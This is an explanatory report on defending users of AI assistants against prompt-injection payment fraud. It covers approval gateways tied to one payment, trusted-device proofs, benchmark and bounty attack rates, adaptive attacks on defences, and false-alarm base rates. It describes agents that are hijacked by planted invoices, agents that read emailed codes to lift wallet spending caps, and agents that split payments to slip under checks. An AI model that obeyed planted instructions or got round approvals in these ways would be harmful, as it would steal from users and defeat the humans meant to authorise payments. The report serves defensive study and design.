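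Her position in the US could be weaker. Regulation E doesn't treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank that this person could no longer use it. The rule on credit cards has a similar exception for someone with "apparent authority" to use the card. It is unsettled whether an AI assistant counts as such a person, and this could decide who pays.

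Variant B is worse for Ana in both places. She wanted to pay €240, and the bank sent it to the account number it received. In the euro area, she may recover the money if her bank failed to carry out the required name check. If the bank warned of a mismatch and her assistant continued, the warning would probably weaken her claim.

Ana could also turn to the assistant's provider, whose terms may cap what it owes. Hua and colleagues propose that providers set money aside and promise, for example, that an agent will pay only approved merchants or stay below a spending limit. If the agent's records show a broken promise, the user automatically receives a fixed sum. In tests on three benchmarks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% when the agents kept better-structured records. Ana would still have to notice the problem and put up a deposit to make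 a claim. A promise to pay only listed account numbers would cover variant B, though one that named only "the plumber" might not.

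## The case for a second factor the agent cannot reach

A bank can enforce limits on Ana's routine payments by itself, but someone has to approve the first payment to a new account. CaMeL's strict policy and Chrome's confirmations also leave such decisions to the user. Ana's approval protects her only if it reaches the bank unaltered. If her answer goes through the assistant's own chat, a hijacked assistant can report a "yes" she never gave or attach a real one to a different payment.

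In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) derive a test from these two failures. An approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action the system then carries out. Like the supporters of isolation, they assume that the attacker controls everything the agent writes and every tool, account and screen it can reach. In a survey they cite, 15 of 21 production agent systems used approvals in some form.

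### From login codes to payment approvals

The first half of the test comes from multi-factor authentication, in which a user logs in with a password and a second proof, such as a code from their phone. The second proof counts as a second factor only if an attacker who controls the first factor can't produce it. If someone types both a password and a code into the same fake login page, the thief gets both, and the code gives no protection. For Ana, the first factor is the assistant, with its access to her accounts. A code sent to an inbox that the assistant reads is therefore not a second factor, even though it would be one against a thief who had stolen only her password.

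In European payment law, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires at least two elements from three categories: something the customer knows, something they have, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. A breach of one element must not make the others unreliable. If an element is on a multi-purpose device such as a phone, the bank must also reduce the risk that someone has compromised the device.

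For remote payments, the regulation adds dynamic linking, which ties an approval to one exact amount and payee. The bank must make the customer aware of both. Changing either voids the authentication code, which the bank can accept only once. If Ana approves €240 for the plumber, nobody can use that approval to send €900 to a stranger. The regulation lets the bank choose the technology, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) has said that the customer's own device doesn't have to compute the code.

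Banks don't need this proof for every payment. The regulation's exemptions work much like a step-up check, which is an extra proof required only for risky actions. A bank may skip the full procedure for payees on the customer's trusted list, although the customer must complete it to add someone to that list. The bank may also skip it for later payments in a regular series and for payments that its fraud monitoring rates as low risk. For remote payments of up to €30, the bank may skip it as long as earlier payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. Surapani and colleagues recommend a similar approach for agents in general, with a decision about authority at each tool call instead of one broad permission at the start.

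A European bank would normally ask Ana to approve a €240 transfer to an account she has never paid. Her assistant could make the transfer without her only if the bank exempted the payment or the assistant had access to the second factor.

### Four ways to ask Ana

| How Ana approves | Can a compromised assistant produce the approval? | Does it cover the exact payment? |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" in the assistant's chat | Yes | No |
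| Emailed code | Yes, if it can read her inbox | No |
| Card on her phone, written by the assistant | No | The text Ana reads may not match the payment |
| Card generated from the payment and signed by a passkey on her phone | No | Yes |

A "yes" in chat fails as a second factor because the assistant writes the question and can also write to the channel where the answer arrives. Kodathala and colleagues give an example from *Agents of Chaos*, a red-team study. Two agents rightly distrusted an email supposedly from their owner, but then checked it by messaging the owner's Discord account, which the attacker might have controlled.

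Many services email a code to confirm a change to an account. In *I-HITL* (2026), Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues tested ten frontier models and found that agents able to read a user's inbox could often pass the emailed-code check on a wallet's spending cap themselves. A month before the paper's current version appeared, PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reported that nine of the ten got past the cap.

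Circle, which makes the wallet, now warns users never to give an agent unrestricted access to the email account that receives the codes. Breckenridge and colleagues consider this sensible but object that it makes users responsible for keeping the agent away from the codes. Ana would find the advice hard to follow, because her assistant needs access to her inbox to find the invoice. She could have the codes sent to a different address, but most people probably wouldn't think of it.

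A card on Ana's phone puts the approval button out of the assistant's reach. But if the assistant also writes the text on the card, she may approve a payment she hasn't seen. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with an email, using 15 language models as approvers. The user had asked the agent to send a report to their boss, and the compromised agent added a hidden copy to an outsider. All 15 models approved the request when they saw only the agent's description, which left out the extra recipient, and all 15 refused it when they saw a card generated from the email itself.

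### Ana's approval, step by step

The last row of the table describes Agent Step-Up (ASU), a gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues. It runs on a separate computer and carries out payments and other actions for the agent. Approval requires a passkey, a pair of cryptographic keys whose private half stays on the user's device. The device uses the private key only after a check such as a fingerprint. Ana's bank would be the natural place for the gateway. If the assistant could still pay through her ordinary banking session, it could bypass the check.

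1. The assistant asks the gateway to send €240 to an account number. The gateway rewrites the request as a fixed description that lists the type of action, the account, the amount, the currency and an expiry time. The assistant's own explanation is not part of the description.
2. The gateway computes a digest, or hash, of the description. Its policy calls for a step-up check because the account is new, so it stores the payment and gives the assistant only a reference number.
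3. Ana opens the approval page, which comes directly from the gateway to her phone. The card on it shows the amount and the account number, both taken from the stored description, and flags a first-time recipient. The page puts the assistant's explanation in a closed box and labels it as untrusted.
4. Ana approves with her fingerprint, and the passkey signs a value that contains the digest.
5. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and sends the stored payment. It refuses if the assistant comes back with a different account number, because the digest no longer matches. It also refuses any attempt to use the approval again.

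In symbols, the gateway computes:

h = SHA-256(Δ)

c = SHA-256(tag, h, id, n, g)

Here Δ is the fixed description, SHA-256 is a standard function for computing digests, and c is the value the passkey signs. The tag is a fixed label for approvals of this kind, id is the reference number, and n is a number the gateway uses only once. If Ana also ticks "allow similar", g is the digest of that standing permission; otherwise it is empty. Because h is part of c, Ana's signature for €240 can't approve any other payment. Anyone with her public key can later check which description her phone signed.

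In variant A, the card would show €900 and a stranger's account, no matter how the assistant explained the payment. Ana would have a good chance of noticing, because she is expecting a plumber's bill for €240.

In variant B, the card shows the right amount but the attacker's account number. The gateway cannot detect that the number belongs to an attacker, and every later step works as designed. The digest matches, the signature is genuine, and the €240 goes to the account shown on the card. Ana can stop the payment only if she compares the number with one she already trusts. Checking it against the notice in her inbox would not help, because the notice contains the same number.

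The first-time-recipient flag may help more than the number does. If Ana has paid this plumber before, the flag should make her wonder why the account is new. On a first bill, the flag is almost useless to her, as is the bank's own new-payee warning.

A payee's name is even less reliable than the flag, unless the bank has checked it against the account. Kodathala and colleagues found that the constraint checks in Google's AP2 blocked all their attempts to change a payment, but that its sample approval card displays a name the merchant chose, while the mandate depends on a separate identifier. Two different payees could therefore look the same to the person approving.

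### How common tools handle approvals

Kodathala and colleagues also examined ten runtimes, the software packages developers use to run agents. They tested nine and reviewed the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. One of the nine, smolagents, had no approval feature.

In eight runtimes, the researchers could measure whether an approval was tied to the exact action. Three runtimes tied the two together. One was only partly protected, because someone who could edit its stored sessions could also change the approved action. In the other four, ordinary software features, such as the function that restarts a paused run, allowed the action to change after approval. None of the seven runtimes tested for floods of approval requests limited how many an agent could raise in a run. By the researchers' reading, none of the ten runtimes produced a signed record that an outsider could check.

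Five runtimes had a weakness that could make an agent pay twice. Each normally accepted an approval only once, but if someone restored the run to an earlier saved state, the same approval worked again.

These results describe what developers get by default, and a careful team could fix several of the problems. The audit leaves out Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, three widely used coding agents whose code is proprietary. It doesn't show how a bank or a consumer assistant handles approvals, but it does give a reason to check what an "approve" button does before relying on it.

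### What a better card changed

In the main experiment, Kodathala and colleagues replayed 609 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. The compromised agent described the action the user wanted but requested the attacker's action. A simulated approver either relied on that description or compared the approval card with what the task called for. In a separate test, 15 models from nine companies judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests.

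| Result | Agent's description | Card generated from the action |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that got past the simulated approver | 54% | 3% |
| The same, banking tasks only | 67% | 0% |
| Attacks that the 15 models refused | 30% | 98% |
| Harmless requests that the 15 models refused | 0% | 16% |

The remaining 3% were actions that the gateway's policy allowed without asking for approval, such as fetching a web page. No people took part in any of these tests. The simulated approver, which Kodathala and colleagues describe as better than any person, compared every detail of the card with the task and never got tired, so its 3% is a best case.

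They also simulated an approver who believes the agent's explanation whenever it is on the screen. For this approver, the card made no difference, and 54% of attacks still succeeded. When they removed the explanation from the card, the success rate fell to 5%. The real models did better, since removing the explanation hardly affected their decisions. Nobody has tested whether Ana would act more like the simulated approver or the real models, so leaving the explanation out seems safer.

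The card is probably better than its 16% refusal rate for harmless requests suggests. To avoid using real content, the team had filled the messages with placeholder text, which appeared on the card but not in the agent's description. Of the 103 refusals, 88 gave the placeholder as a reason, and without those the rate would have been about 2%. The same flaw doesn't explain why the models caught 98% of attacks, since they would still have caught 92% if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder had counted as a miss.

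The models did worst, at 88%, when the attacker replaced one plausible value with another. These attacks are the closest in the study to variant B, because one of them swapped digits in an account number. But the models could compare the card with the user's request, whereas Ana's request contains no account number.

Tying the approval to the action gave the clearest results. An attacker who changed the action after approval succeeded every time when the approval covered only a session, but never with ASU. Microsoft's approval design also blocked this attack, so the protection doesn't depend on one team's software. Kodathala and colleagues say that the basic idea isn't new and that they contribute the attacks and the measurements.

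The legal form of dynamic linking covers only the amount and the payee. For bank payments, a card with just those two details works nearly as well as the full card. It let through 1% of the forged banking attacks, while the full card let through none. It works less well for other actions, because an attacker can hide the harm in the text of an email or in an extra recipient.

### What the second device did not add

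ASU puts the card on the user's phone, but using the phone made almost no difference in tests. Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with a version that showed the same card on the agent's own computer, drawn by software the agent couldn't alter. The results were identical in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 combinations of scripted attack and simulated approver.

The three exceptions came from the "allow similar" option, which only the phone version offered, and not from the device itself. The option helped a fairly attentive approver but harmed a careless one. For the careless approver, the attack's success rate rose from 30% to 70% because one hasty approval also covered later actions.

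A trusted card on the computer did as well as one on a phone largely because the experiment let the attacker control the agent but never the computer's display. That assumption can fail, since some of Zenity's demonstrations against Comet and Gemini gave the attacker full control of the machine. Such an attacker could put a false card on Ana's screen and click the button, but still couldn't reach a phone that the assistant can't operate.

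Even with ASU's limits on how often an agent could ask, an attacker who kept asking also eventually got a simulated person to approve in 45% to 60% of runs. And no approval system can stop an action that the policy allows without approval. In one test, an agent split $500 into ten payments of $50, each too small to trigger a check. A limit on the total stopped this attack completely, which is a good reason to combine approvals with a budget.

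Kodathala and colleagues also used Tamarin, a program that checks proofs about security protocols, to show that ASU ties each approval to one action and uses it only once. The full guarantee that Ana approved the payment rests on three assumptions: she decides from the card and not from the assistant's explanation, nobody else can register the first passkey in her name, and the approval page shows the same payment that it sends to the phone to sign. Tamarin found an attack when the team removed any one of them. The last assumption matters because passkeys don't display what they sign. ASU relies on the page and the phone being secure, and a bank that receives a signature can't tell whether Ana's phone was secure.

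### Why a trusted device is necessary

Breckenridge and colleagues at Cornell Tech and Yale ask how a bank could know that a person approved an action. Their term "inalienable human-in-the-loop" means an agent can't take an action without explicit human approval, even if it controls the computer the person is using.

They first prove that this is impossible with only a person, an agent-controlled device and a service such as a bank. The proof doesn't depend on a weakness in any particular product.

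1. Suppose that some method works, so that when Ana receives a request and approves it, the bank ends up with a proof it accepts.
2. Ana starts with no secret that the assistant lacks. What she sends depends only on the messages she receives, all of which pass through the assistant, and on whether she says yes.
3. The assistant can therefore run a copy of Ana's side of the method and supply the "yes" itself.
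4. The bank receives the same messages as it would from a real approval, so it accepts the proof, although Ana never saw the request.

More complicated steps for Ana wouldn't help. The proof holds even if she could do cryptography in her head, because the assistant could copy that too. A password she chose earlier would stay secret from the assistant only until she typed it into the computer the assistant controls.

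The way out is to add a trusted device, but it only works if it can communicate with both Ana and the bank in a way the assistant can't imitate. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that a secure method exists if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The device can show Ana something the assistant can't read, or Ana can send the device something the assistant can't fake.
- The bank can send the device something the assistant can't read, or the device can send the bank something the assistant can't fake.

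For example, a device with a private screen could display "€240 to this account" and a fresh code. Ana could safely type the code into the compromised computer, because the assistant can't learn it until she has seen the payment and decided to approve it. Alternatively, she could approve the payment by pressing a button on the device. The button sends only a yes, so the device also needs a screen the assistant can't alter. Otherwise the assistant could show her one payment while she approved another.

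### What the device must prove

The bank can't see Ana's device, so it needs evidence from the manufacturer, called attestation. This is a digital signature that the bank can trace back to a company such as Google or Ledger. The device has to establish three things:

- It generated the signing key in secure hardware, and neither Ana nor the assistant can copy the key out.
- The assistant can't put a false request on its screen.
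- Each approval needs a physical act that software can't simulate, such as a fingerprint scan.

On a phone, all of these also depend on evidence that the approval app is genuine and that nobody has tampered with the operating system.

Breckenridge and colleagues distinguish two levels of protection. The weak form assumes that the user is honest and won't help the agent get around the check. The strong form holds even if the user wants to delegate approval, perhaps because the requests are annoying.

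| Device or method | Protection | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code by text or email | Neither | An agent with access to the messages can read the code |
| Authenticator app that generates codes | Neither | It never shows the action, and the agent can copy its secret during setup |
| Security key without a screen | Neither | The user relies on the computer to describe the action |
| Push-approval app such as Duo | Neither | The service gets no proof that the key belongs to the user's phone |
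| Handheld card reader from a bank | Weak | A user could leave the card in a reader connected to the computer and share the PIN |
| Wultra Talisman, a token with a screen and keypad | Strong | It meets all three requirements |
| Ledger wallet with a special app | Strong | It meets all three requirements |
| Phone with the Countersign app | Strong | It meets all three requirements if the operating system is intact |

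The list is stricter than everyday security advice. A security key without a screen protects well against fake login pages, but it can't show Ana whether she is approving €240 or €900. The bank's card reader is the most promising option for her, because it already exists and she has no wish to cheat. In the mode the researchers consider, she types the payment details into the reader herself. This stops the assistant from changing them, but it doesn't help if she copies a false account number.

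### Countersign

Breckenridge and colleagues built a prototype, Countersign, because few existing devices met the requirements. The Android version creates its key in the phone's secure hardware, which requires a fingerprint or face scan for every signature. With each approval, the service also gets a fresh statement from Google that the app is genuine and the operating system unmodified. The app stops other apps from drawing over the approval screen and signs the exact text it shows there.

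The iPhone version is weaker because Apple provides no equivalent statement about the operating system, so the service has to assume that nobody has removed the phone's built-in restrictions. The Ledger version avoids both problems with its own screen and buttons, but the user has to buy the device. The team tested all three versions on real hardware and published the code.

Countersign works only if the service adopts it, so Ana couldn't use it to protect an account at a bank that hasn't. The key has no backup, because a copy would let someone else approve payments, so a user who loses the phone has to register again. Even the Android version relies on the operating system to display the right text. Google once offered a feature in which secure hardware drew the approval screen, but withdrew it because few developers used it and it was expensive to maintain.

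A bank in the EU may not be able to make a phone app the only way to authenticate. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council of the EU adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation on October 29, 2026. According to *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, banks will have to provide free authentication methods that don't depend solely on a smartphone. Customers without a smartphone could use a token or card reader.

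The paper includes no user tests and doesn't address whether people understand a request or simply approve it. The strong form it describes also protects the bank, because a customer can't falsely claim later that the agent gave the approval. This could hurt Ana in variant B, because her approval would be genuine and the bank would have signed proof that the attacker's account number was on the screen when she gave it.

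## Do the defences hold against attackers who adapt?

If Ana's bank only allows payments to accounts on her list, it will refuse to pay a stranger's account no matter how many times an attacker tries. Trained models and detectors stop each attack only with some probability, and the published attack success rates come from tests with a limited number of attempts. OpenAI and Anthropic see a falling rate as real progress. Supporters of isolation and outside limits reply that attackers choose the text and can try again, so a low rate in a test may not mean much for someone whose money is at risk.

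### What repeated attempts add

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the odds of the next attempt, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The attacker's chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At 1% per attempt, this comes to about 10% over 10 attempts, 63% over 100 and 99% over 500.

Measured results grow more slowly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a Gray Swan benchmark that show this pattern clearly, though they are for a 2025 model and are now mainly of historical interest.

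| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The gap probably arose because some cases were much easier to attack than others, so attempts on the same case tended to succeed or fail together. All three results fit a simple model in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of cases and no chance on the other 37%. Under this model, the attacker succeeds 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 34% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Three figures can't prove that any case is unbreakable, because a range of cases from easy to very hard would fit them too. Someone would have to try the surviving cases a thousand times to find out.

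A test of Opus 5 shows the same clustering. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that an automated attacker had succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts against the model while the model was operating a computer. All of the successes, about 15, came in the same one of the 14 scenarios. If every attempt had carried the same 0.54% chance, the attacker would be expected to have breached about nine scenarios.

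When attempts are correlated, an attacker gains less by repeatedly targeting one person. If Ana's errand is one of the cases that are hard to attack, the hundredth malicious email is not much more dangerous than the first. But correlation helps an attacker who targets many users of the same model, because the attacker can subscribe to the product, practise on their own account and send out only the text that worked. The text that reaches Ana could then have a success rate far above the average in any test.

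Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real life, because real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking and risk detection each time they try. This is a good argument for a company's private agent, but a weaker one for a consumer assistant, because attackers can buy the same assistant and practise on it without the victim seeing their attempts, although the provider might notice them.

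### The current Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan built its current benchmark for indirect prompt injection with several AI developers and two government bodies, America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. Contestants looked for attacks in 28 scenarios that covered coding, computer use and other tools. The attacks had to cause irreversible harm, such as deleted data or a payment the user never intended. The first edition used 1,130 of these attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. The benchmark estimates an attacker's chance of succeeding within 1, 10 or 15 attempts. In September 2026 Anthropic reported results from a larger edition, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

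| Model and edition | One attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, September | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Opus 5, July | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 5, September | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Fable 5, September | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

For the Claude models, retries helped the attacker nearly as much as the formula predicts, though rounding makes the smallest figures imprecise. Fifteen attempts are too few to show where the success rate levels off. The older Gray Swan benchmark went up to 100 attempts, but Anthropic dropped it because Claude models had been near the best possible score for several releases.

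Other companies' models did worse. In September, 9.2% of attackers succeeded within 15 attempts against the best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash. For most, the figure was between 24% and 53%. Opus 5's figure rose from 2.0% to 4.8% between the two editions. New attacks may explain much of the rise, but the September test also ran with safety classifiers that passed some requests to the older Opus 4.8, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

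The benchmark is good for comparing models because each one faces the same attacks. It is a weaker test of how a model would resist a determined attacker, because it uses fixed attacks that people developed against other models, while a thief would practise on the assistant they were targeting. Models that competitors attacked directly tend to do worse, so Anthropic now leaves them out of the comparison. This is fair to the companies, but it means the published figures cover only models that the competitors weren't trying to beat.

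Companies other than Anthropic have published few figures for repeated attempts. VentureBeat compared the companies' safety documents in spring 2026 and found that OpenAI gave a single score on known attacks, while Google and Meta published no results for repeated attempts. OpenAI later added more results for GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks rarely worked directly through the chat but worked more often through tools and outside content, the route an attacker would use against Ana.

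### Bounties and competitions

A live bug bounty lets people attack current models and learn from the responses. In June 2026 Anthropic published the results of a one-week bounty that it ran with Gray Swan, using 11 new scenarios. The share of attacks that succeeded was 0.19% against both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, 3.08% against GPT-5.5 and 6.66% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. The highest rate against any model was 14.29%. Anthropic tested its own models without the extra protections in its products.

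The rules kept these rates low in two ways. Gray Swan hid the models' identities, so competitors couldn't easily prepare for a particular one. Competitors could also submit only one successful attack per scenario against each model. The total therefore includes all their failed attempts but counts a working attack only once, whereas a criminal would keep using it.

The measured attack success rate depends heavily on the design of the test. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8's rate was 0.19% in the bounty, 7.03% against an automated attacker in coding tests and 31.5% in Anthropic's browser test. Each rate reflects the scenarios, attackers and rules of its test, so none of them is the model's "true" rate.

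A three-week public competition run by Gray Swan, with $40,000 in prizes, drew 464 participants, who made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the attack and hid it from the user, so the 3% excludes attacks that worked but that a user might have noticed.

Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* uses results from Gray Swan's public platform to show that a low success rate per attempt can mislead. About one chat in 25 produced a violation, yet the platform recorded a 100% attack success rate across 50 agents from ten laboratories. Between 15% and 50% of attacks also worked on other models.

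Competitions are good at finding weaknesses but less useful for estimating Ana's risk. Participants decide where to spend their time, so the success rates partly reflect which models and scenarios looked promising to them. A thief could also earn much more from an attack than a participant could win in prize money, and so has more reason to keep working on it.

### Attackers who study the defence

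*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for the majority of them.

The 12 defences included spotlighting, StruQ and Meta SecAlign, and supporters of training have built on all three. Some of the researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so they had no obvious interest in making model-based defences look bad. But they gave their attackers large computing budgets and asked whether each defence could fail, not how much it would cost to defeat, so the study doesn't rule out OpenAI's more modest aim of making attacks expensive. They also tested research defences published in 2025 or earlier, not current products.

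Anthropic has since published a retest of current models. It used a stronger version of Gray Swan's automated attacker for coding tasks, which Gray Swan had trained with more time and more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with and without Anthropic's probes for planted instructions. There were 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on | Scenarios breached with probes on |
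|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |

The stronger attacker raised the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 2.7% to 90.9%, with no change to the model. The probes blocked most of those attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

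These figures may not reflect the risk to an ordinary user. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test, and Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test. A classifier also passed many of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a breach. That is encouraging, but the classifier had already removed the requests it rated most suspicious, so the rest may have been easier to resist. Sonnet 5 handled all its own requests in the earlier test, so its rise from 0.3% to 19.5% is easier to interpret.

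The stronger attacker was tested only on coding tasks. A browser agent might not do as badly, but the browser results don't show that it would do better. Anthropic's September browser test reused attacks that testers had developed against Opus 4.7. Fable 5.1 with auto mode had no breaches in 110 scenarios, which shows that it resists those attacks, but not how well it would resist an attacker who had practised against auto mode itself.

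Developers recognise the problem. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes testing with an automated attacker that revises its attempts based on the system's responses, because weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable the system is.

### Have intent-change detectors faced such attackers?

A few defences have been tested against attackers who adapt, and the results are poor. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested web agent defences on deceptive pages. One of these, DeAction, checks whether each proposed action fits the user's task, much like the second-model monitors that Ana's assistant might use.

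The study's headline figure, an average attack success rate of about 92%, is a poor measure of how much adaptation helps attackers. The standard pages already succeeded about 90% of the time against agents with no defence, and most of the defences made almost no difference even before the attacker adapted. The effect of adaptation is easier to judge from the defences that had blocked some of the standard attacks.

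| Defence and type of agent | Standard attack succeeded | Adapted attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| DeAction, agent that sees only screenshots | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| DeAction, agent that also reads page elements | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| SnapGuard, agent that sees only screenshots | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| SnapGuard, agent that also reads page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |

SnapGuard looks for signs of injection in the page and doesn't check the user's intent. It had the best scores against standard attacks but lost most of its advantage when the attacker adapted. DeAction's results changed little under adaptive attacks for agents that also read page elements, but it had stopped few attacks on those agents to begin with. It also flagged 43 of 60 harmless runs with those agents.

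Zhang and colleagues used a small open model both as the agent and as DeAction's judge. A stronger judge might have done better, and a current commercial agent might have ignored more of the pages. The adapted pages also worked on two other small models without further changes, with average success rates of 84% to 95%. This suggests that an attacker could practise on one system and then attack another.

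Defenders can adapt too. When the team retrained another detector on the benchmark's pages, none of the standard attacks worked, but the detector also flagged 39% of harmless pop-up pages in one setting and 77% in the other. The attack success rates were measured on the standard pages, so they don't show how long the improvement would last against an attacker who adapted again.

Adaptive attacks have also beaten other kinds of intent detector. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which attackers evaded detectors that, like TaskTracker, use a model's activations to detect task drift. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, including MELON, which repeats a run without the user's request. AlignmentCheck, AgentWatcher, DRIFT and DriftNet got their high scores on fixed or recorded attacks, so those scores don't show whether they hold against attackers who adapt.

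An attacker who knows about an intent detector may not need to fool it, because they can choose a fraud it wasn't designed to catch. Instead of hiding the obvious change of task in variant A, they can use variant B, where the task doesn't change. A test that lets attackers reword a malicious goal but not choose a different one will miss this.

### Guarantees that don't depend on the wording

In cryptography, by contrast, Nasr and colleagues explain that a formal security property covers every possible attacker who meets certain assumptions, such as a limit on computing power. If the guarantee holds, p is zero for the attacks it covers, and 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ stays at zero for any number of attempts.

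Several defences for agents offer similar guarantees. None guarantees that the agent is safe overall, and each relies on conditions that someone has to maintain.

| Defence | What planted text cannot do, however it is worded | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Add a step to the plan | The planner never sees untrusted content, and the interpreter works correctly |
| Masked web pages | Reach the planner | The software hides everything an attacker can write |
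| Allowlist of account numbers | Send money to an unlisted account | The agent can't edit the list, every payment passes the check, and the listed numbers are right |
| Total budget | Take more than the budget | The agent can't reset or raise it, and no other route leads to the money |
| Approval tied to one payment | Reuse Ana's approval for a different payment | Her device is secure, and she decides from the payment details it shows |

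An adaptive attacker will therefore look for a false assumption. In earlier examples, a masking method left much of the untrusted text visible, and an agent clicked the wrong button although its program had run exactly as written. In the Grok theft, the attacker first unlocked the wallet's ability to make transfers. An attacker would not have needed better wording in any of these cases, because the weakness was in the surrounding system.

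These weaknesses are still easier to fix than a model's tendency to obey planted instructions. A developer who finds a second route to the bank account can close it and check that it stays closed. When a model obeys a planted instruction, the developer can train it on that example but can't list every other text that would have the same effect. This is the best argument for using fixed rules wherever the important facts, such as the payee and the amount, are simple enough for ordinary software to check.

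Training is still needed alongside the guarantees, because a model that usually recognises fraud reduces the losses that the rules allow. But the model can't be the only protection for an account that the owner could not afford to lose.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful test would copy how a careful thief works. Independent attackers would practise as much as they wanted on the complete product, with its safeguards on, and then have one attempt to attack each of many errands they had never seen. Current tests tend to measure either old attacks on new models or new attacks on the scenarios used for practice. A test on unseen errands would show how well a rehearsed attack works against someone like Ana.

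The test should include payments to false account numbers, and attackers should be free to choose between variant A and variant B. Results for each scenario at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts would help separate errands that never fail from those that take more attempts to break.

If none of n independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 attacks, all of them unsuccessful. Correlated attacks provide less evidence, so testing a thousand versions of one invoice is less informative than testing a thousand different errands.

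The cost of an attack matters as well. Suppose a thief sends a false notice to 10,000 people who each have a €240 bill. At a success rate of 0.1%, the thief can expect to steal €2,400, which may not pay for the weeks of work. At 10%, the thief can expect €240,000. OpenAI's strategy would look sound for small payments, even without a guarantee, if outside teams regularly spent more on developing attacks than the attacks could bring in, but not if a cheap attack kept working after each round of training.

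The assumptions behind isolation and payment limits need testing. Researchers could offer prizes for getting untrusted text past a mask, finding a payment route that avoids the bank's check, or changing an allowlist through the agent. One success would disprove the assumption it targeted, and the developer could then fix the fault and invite people to try again.

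## Can alarms and approvals work at scale?

Because most of Ana's errands will involve no attacker, a detector that watches all of them can raise so many false alarms that nobody takes a real one seriously. Even an approval tied to the exact payment can fail if Ana gives it without reading the details.

### Ten attacks in a million sessions

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people run a million sessions with their assistants, and attackers hijack ten of them. A detector raises an alarm in 95% of the hijacked sessions and in 1% of the others. It catches nine or ten attacks and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 1,050 is real.

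If r is the share of sessions that attackers hijack, s the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

A better detection rate hardly helps, because even if the detector caught all ten attacks, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 before half the alarms were real. A false-alarm rate of 1% is already optimistic, since the monitors that Abbasi and colleagues tested wrongly flagged between 4% and 31% of runs. *CURA* (2026) offers alarms for computer-use agents with a certified limit on false alarms, but a certified limit of 1% would still allow 10,000 false alarms in this example.

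If Ana ran one session a day, she would get a false alarm about every hundred days and face a real attack about once in 270 years. The interruptions would be a small burden, but every alarm she ever saw would probably be false, so she would have good reason to start dismissing them.

The result improves if the detector checks less. Suppose 1 in 20 sessions includes a payment, 1 in 10 payments goes to a new payee, and all ten attackers want money sent to an account the user has never paid.

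| What the detector checks | Number checked | Real alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every session | 1,000,000 | 9.5 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| Payments | 50,000 | 9.5 | 500 | 1 in 54 |
| Payments to new payees | 5,000 | 9.5 | 50 | 1 in 6 |

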